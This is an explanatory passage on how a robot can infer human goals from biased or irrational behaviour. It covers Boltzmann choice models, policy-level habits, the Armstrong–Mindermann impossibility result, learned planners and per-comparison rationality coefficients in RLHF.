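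A robot with the right model of a bias can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, demonstrate this by altering the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning ahead:

V(s) = max over actions of the average of [reward + γ · V(next state)]

V(s) is the value of state s, γ is the discount factor, and the average is over the possible next states. Changing one part of the equation at a time gives models of people with different biases.

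| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Choosing the maximum | Random slips, as in the Boltzmann rule |
| Chances of each next state | Optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control |
| Size of the rewards | Distorted weighing of gains and losses |
| Adding rewards over time | Caring only about the most intense moment |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness |

They simulated these people in 20 small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions, and always gave the robot the correct model. After observing 30 steps, the robot inferred the reward better from a biased person than from a rational one for at least one strength of every bias except the distorted weighing of gains and losses. Moderate optimism was the most informative.

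A bias helps when it makes people with different goals behave differently. Suppose one option is better than another by 1 under one goal and by 2 under a second. A perfect chooser takes the better option every time under both goals, so their choices can't distinguish the two. A person with a β of 1 takes it 73 percent of the time under the first goal and 88 percent under the second, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell the goals apart. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases perfect choices reveal nothing about the reward, while Boltzmann choices reveal it completely once the observer knows their exact frequencies.

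Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulator, where a driver had one of four possible preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever their preference. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The robot's log loss was 1.38 for the seven-step drivers, almost exactly what it would have been without watching them. For the three-step drivers it was 0.69, which corresponds to a typical probability of 50 percent for the true preference, compared with 25 percent without watching. They also used Levine and Koltun's method to infer a reward from the demonstrations. Planning with the inferred reward earned 86 percent of the possible reward after seven-step demonstrations and 94 percent after three-step ones.

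The robot loses this benefit if it wrongly assumes Boltzmann choice. When a short-sighted person chooses a nearby reward, the robot then takes that choice as evidence that they place little value on a distant one, just as a robot that assumes the wrong discount factor would.

In the random worlds, mistaking other biases for Boltzmann choice with a β of 10 increased the log loss far more than the biases themselves did. In some cases the robot would have done better to keep its prior. An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. The robot usually did better than under the Boltzmann assumption if it got the kind of bias right but its strength wrong, or if it confused a short planning horizon with heavy discounting.

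Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, so part of the damage may come from overconfidence rather than from the Boltzmann rule itself. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that fitting β would have reduced the damage for some biases. Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, because to score the robot with real people they would have had to know both the bias and the true reward.

### Errors that last

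The Boltzmann rule also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, but people have habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single actions or trajectories:

P(π | θ) is proportional to exp(β · J(π, θ))

Here π is a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation, and J is the average total reward it earns. The person in effect draws one policy and keeps it, so they are likely to repeat their errors. The robot can update its belief about which policy they have by watching their first few actions.

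A repeated habit then counts as one piece of evidence, like Alice's five proxies from the same faulty simulator. If 30 percent of people habitually walk the longer way around a kitchen counter, ten trips to the left favour the hypothesis that left is shorter for this person by only 2.3 to 1, compared with 4,800 to 1 if the ten choices were independent. Real habits are less strict, and the model also includes policies that go left on some trips and right on others.

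There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained neural networks to sample them and to update the robot's predictions. They tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. It did about as well as models trained to imitate people, both at predicting people's actions and at helping an AI partner work with them, and it used far less human data. The reward was known in these tests, so they don't show how much the method would improve goal inference.

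A policy distribution still assumes that the person's policy stays the same, which isn't true of someone learning a task. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers. If we assume only that the person's average regret per choice falls towards zero, the robot can keep guessing that their latest choice is the best one. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, these guesses lose at most 1 more in total than the person's own choices do.

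The robot can't learn the rest of the person's preferences this way. Someone who always watches thrillers may dislike everything else or may like all genres equally, and has no regret in either case. No method can guarantee that its average error about the rewards will shrink.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a better result when the person applies the Boltzmann rule to their current estimate of the rewards and that estimate converges on the truth. The robot calculates the share of the person's choices that goes to each genre and takes the logarithms of those shares. With a β of 1, someone who watches thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and dramas 10 percent values comedies 0.69 less than thrillers and dramas 1.79 less. The early experiments distort these shares, but the distortion shrinks as choices accumulate. If the person's total error over T choices grows in proportion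 to √T, the robot's grows only slightly faster, so its average error falls.

The bound is loose for options that the person hardly ever chooses, and the robot has to know β. These results are theorems, and no experiment has yet tested the method on people. They agree with Chan and colleagues' findings in one respect: a person who stops making mistakes stops revealing how much they value anything but their favourite.

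### Can the robot learn the goal and the decision process together?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a robot can't learn from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how they decide. Learning both would be convenient because people have hundreds of biases, and nobody knows them all. The paper describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a decision process that turns any reward function into behaviour. A pair fits if p(R) is what the person does.

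Every reward function belongs to a pair that fits. The proof takes one line: let p be the process that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. For a person who always takes the gravel path through the garden, all of these explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How they decide |
|---|---|
| To spare the flowers | They pick the best route |
| Nothing | They take the gravel path regardless |
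| To take the gravel path, for its own sake | They do whatever is rewarded at once |
| To crush the flowers | They always pick the worst route |

The proof assumes that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations can't help. New environments don't help either, although they resolve other ambiguities in reward learning. A robot that accepted the last explanation and tried to help would drive straight across the beds. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using an earlier theorem, that whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function that fits the person's behavior will be at least half the largest regret possible.

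The Boltzmann rule also allows the last explanation. β and the reward enter the rule only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves the likelihoods unchanged. The gravel path has a likelihood of 0.665 under goal 2 with β = 1, and the same likelihood under the opposite of goal 2 with β = −1. Designers exclude this possibility by assuming that people have a positive β, but no amount of this data could confirm that assumption.

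### Why simplicity does not exclude the absurd explanations

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help here, where an explanation's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any pair that fits also yields the behaviour, by applying p to R. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
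2. The absurd pairs take only a few extra lines once the behaviour is written down. One line, for example, gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.

A sensible explanation probably needs more information than an absurd one, because it has to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was, and the behaviour doesn't contain this. Suppose this takes 1,000 bits, while an absurd explanation adds 100 bits to the behaviour. A prior that halves with every extra bit would then favour the absurd explanation by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰.

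Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the alternatives. Their evidence is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and people, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes. Nobody has found a simple rule for making these judgements, despite centuries of trying. The problem of the reversed goal doesn't depend on this conjecture. Adding a minus sign to both the goal and the decision process takes almost no extra code, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

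The result depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest program. But designing it would require already knowing the right explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann also expect that requiring the goal and the decision process to be equally complex would fail, because one could build other absurd pairs that divide the complexity between them.

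### What a robot has to assume

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs not drawn from observing behaviour about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. A robot would need some of these assumptions too. For example, it might assume that people who say they regret a choice usually mean it, although people sometimes say things they don't mean, as when they praise an unwanted gift out of politeness.

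Looking inside the person's head might help but would also require assumptions. In one of their examples, Alice has strong cards at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have guessed from his confidence that he holds even better cards. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Reading the program in Alice's head would show whether she was estimating her odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if we already knew what each part of the program stood for.

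Watching a person in several tasks narrows the possibilities if we assume that they decide in the same way each time, because a bias that explains one task then has to explain the others. Shah and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out the reversed goal, since a person could make the worst choice in every task. Using several types of feedback doesn't rule it out either, because someone could reverse their comparisons as well as their demonstrations. But if the robot assumes that people answer comparisons better than chance, it can use the answers to tell the goal from its reverse. It can then use that goal to study what goes wrong in the demonstrations.

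### Learning how people plan

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's decision processes with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what a person will do. Once the network is trained, they can infer a person's reward function by adjusting the reward until the predictions match the person's behaviour. They compared two ways around the impossibility result.

- **Known goals:** The network first learns from 7,000 tasks in which the robot knows the person's reward, and then infers the reward in 1,000 others.
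- **Near-optimal people:** The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner. It then adjusts itself and its guesses about the rewards together, using 8,000 tasks with unknown rewards.

The tasks were random mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards. There were six kinds of simulated people: a perfect planner, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and two that were tempted by immediate rewards, only one of which foresaw the temptation. Each kind also had a version that made random slips. The score is the reward earned by planning with the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged here over the kinds of people.

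| Method | People without random slips | People with random slips | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes perfect planning | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network assumes Boltzmann choice | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network learns from known goals | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network starts near optimal and adapts | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner, no network | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the decision process was better on average than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that what the robot gained by learning biases was much less than what it lost by using a network, which plans only approximately. With a perfect planner as the demonstrator, the exact planning algorithm scored 98, against 87 for learning from known goals and 89 for starting near optimal. (The paper's text gives 86 for the latter, which its table lists for a variant.)

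This conclusion holds for people who don't slip at random, even if they have other biases. For people who did slip, both learning methods did far better than the exact planner, which scored only 9 for two kinds of these people. The exact planner didn't properly account for slips, and the paper doesn't report how it would have done with a suitable β.

A network that learned everything at once, without first imitating a perfect planner, illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result most clearly. It scored 3, so its inferred goals were almost worthless, yet it predicted people's actions in new mazes better than any other method. With a perfect planner as the demonstrator, it predicted 72 percent of the actions, compared with 64 percent for the network that started near optimal and 26 percent for the exact planner. Prediction was hard because several actions were often equally good. But the ranking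 by prediction was the reverse of the ranking by inferred goals, so a designer who chose the model with the most accurate predictions would have chosen the one with the least accurate inferred goals.

When the goal is known, a robot can learn specific details of how a person decides. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people with imperfect memory in a T-shaped maze. Each person had to look at an object in a side room, remember it, and walk to the matching end of the maze. At each step, they had a fixed chance of forgetting each sighting of the object, and they acted as well as possible given their memory. With perfect memory, they looked once and left. With a 40 percent chance of forgetting, they stayed to look several times, and with a 70 percent chance they went back to check. Those who forgot everything right away guessed without looking.

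A robot that assumed perfect memory might conclude that the person who lingered enjoyed being in the room. Zhu and colleagues' robot instead kept a set of possible forgetting rates and simulated what a person with each rate would currently remember. It then gave more weight to the rates that best predicted the person's next step. After 100 steps, its estimate of the forgetting rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, was off by less than 0.01 on average.

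Zhu and colleagues also trained a robot assistant that could remind the person of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them where to go. It learned to leave people with good memories alone, to remind moderately forgetful people just before they had to choose, and to give direct instructions to those who would have forgotten the reminder. The robot was given the reward and the kind of memory failure throughout, so it only had to estimate the failure's strength. The simulated people also had exactly the type of memory that the robot's model assumed.

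### A separate β for every answer

In RLHF, developers can't easily give people a reward function for calibration, and the same person may be careful with one question and fall for a well-known fallacy in the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes a method in which a language model judges each comparison separately and estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the person's choice. The comparison then gets its own coefficient:

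β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (t − D)))

The threshold t sets how likely bias must be before β falls substantially, and k sets how sharply it falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 20 percent chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80 percent chance gets 0.05. The judge considers the person's answer as well as the question, so someone who avoids the fallacy in a tricky question keeps a high β.

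The experiments used questions designed to provoke biases. In a famous example, people read about a politically active woman named Linda and tend to say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true. The researchers simulated biased people by labelling the biased answer as better three times as often as the correct one.

No fixed β can help with such data. A reward function fitted to the labels will score the biased answer higher whenever most people prefer it, and changing β only changes the size of the gap. With a separate β for each label, the correct answer scores higher if the labels favoring it have more than three times the β of those favoring the biased answer.

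In tests on 2,900 questions, a model with 7 billion parameters chose the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time before training. Training with any of several fixed values of β, or with random ones, lowered this to about 1.7 percent. Training instead with a separate β for each comparison raised it to 67.6 percent, and the model's score on a general test of truthfulness did not change significantly. When biased labels outnumbered correct ones by five to one, the model still chose the correct answer 53.5 percent of the time.

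The method works only for biases that the judge can recognize. After the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct its consistent errors, the judge picked out the more biased answer in 82 percent of pairs. For the 21 biases on which it was more than 85 percent accurate, training with a separate β improved the results by more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed β. The improvement was at most one point for the four biases on which the judge's accuracy was close to chance.

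The judge's verdicts are normative assumptions, because they come from outside the preference data and determine which choices count as mistakes. They are easy to defend in Linda's case, where probability theory gives the right answer. But when someone turns down a fair bet because losing would hurt more than winning would please them, the judge must decide whether that is a bias or part of what the person wants.
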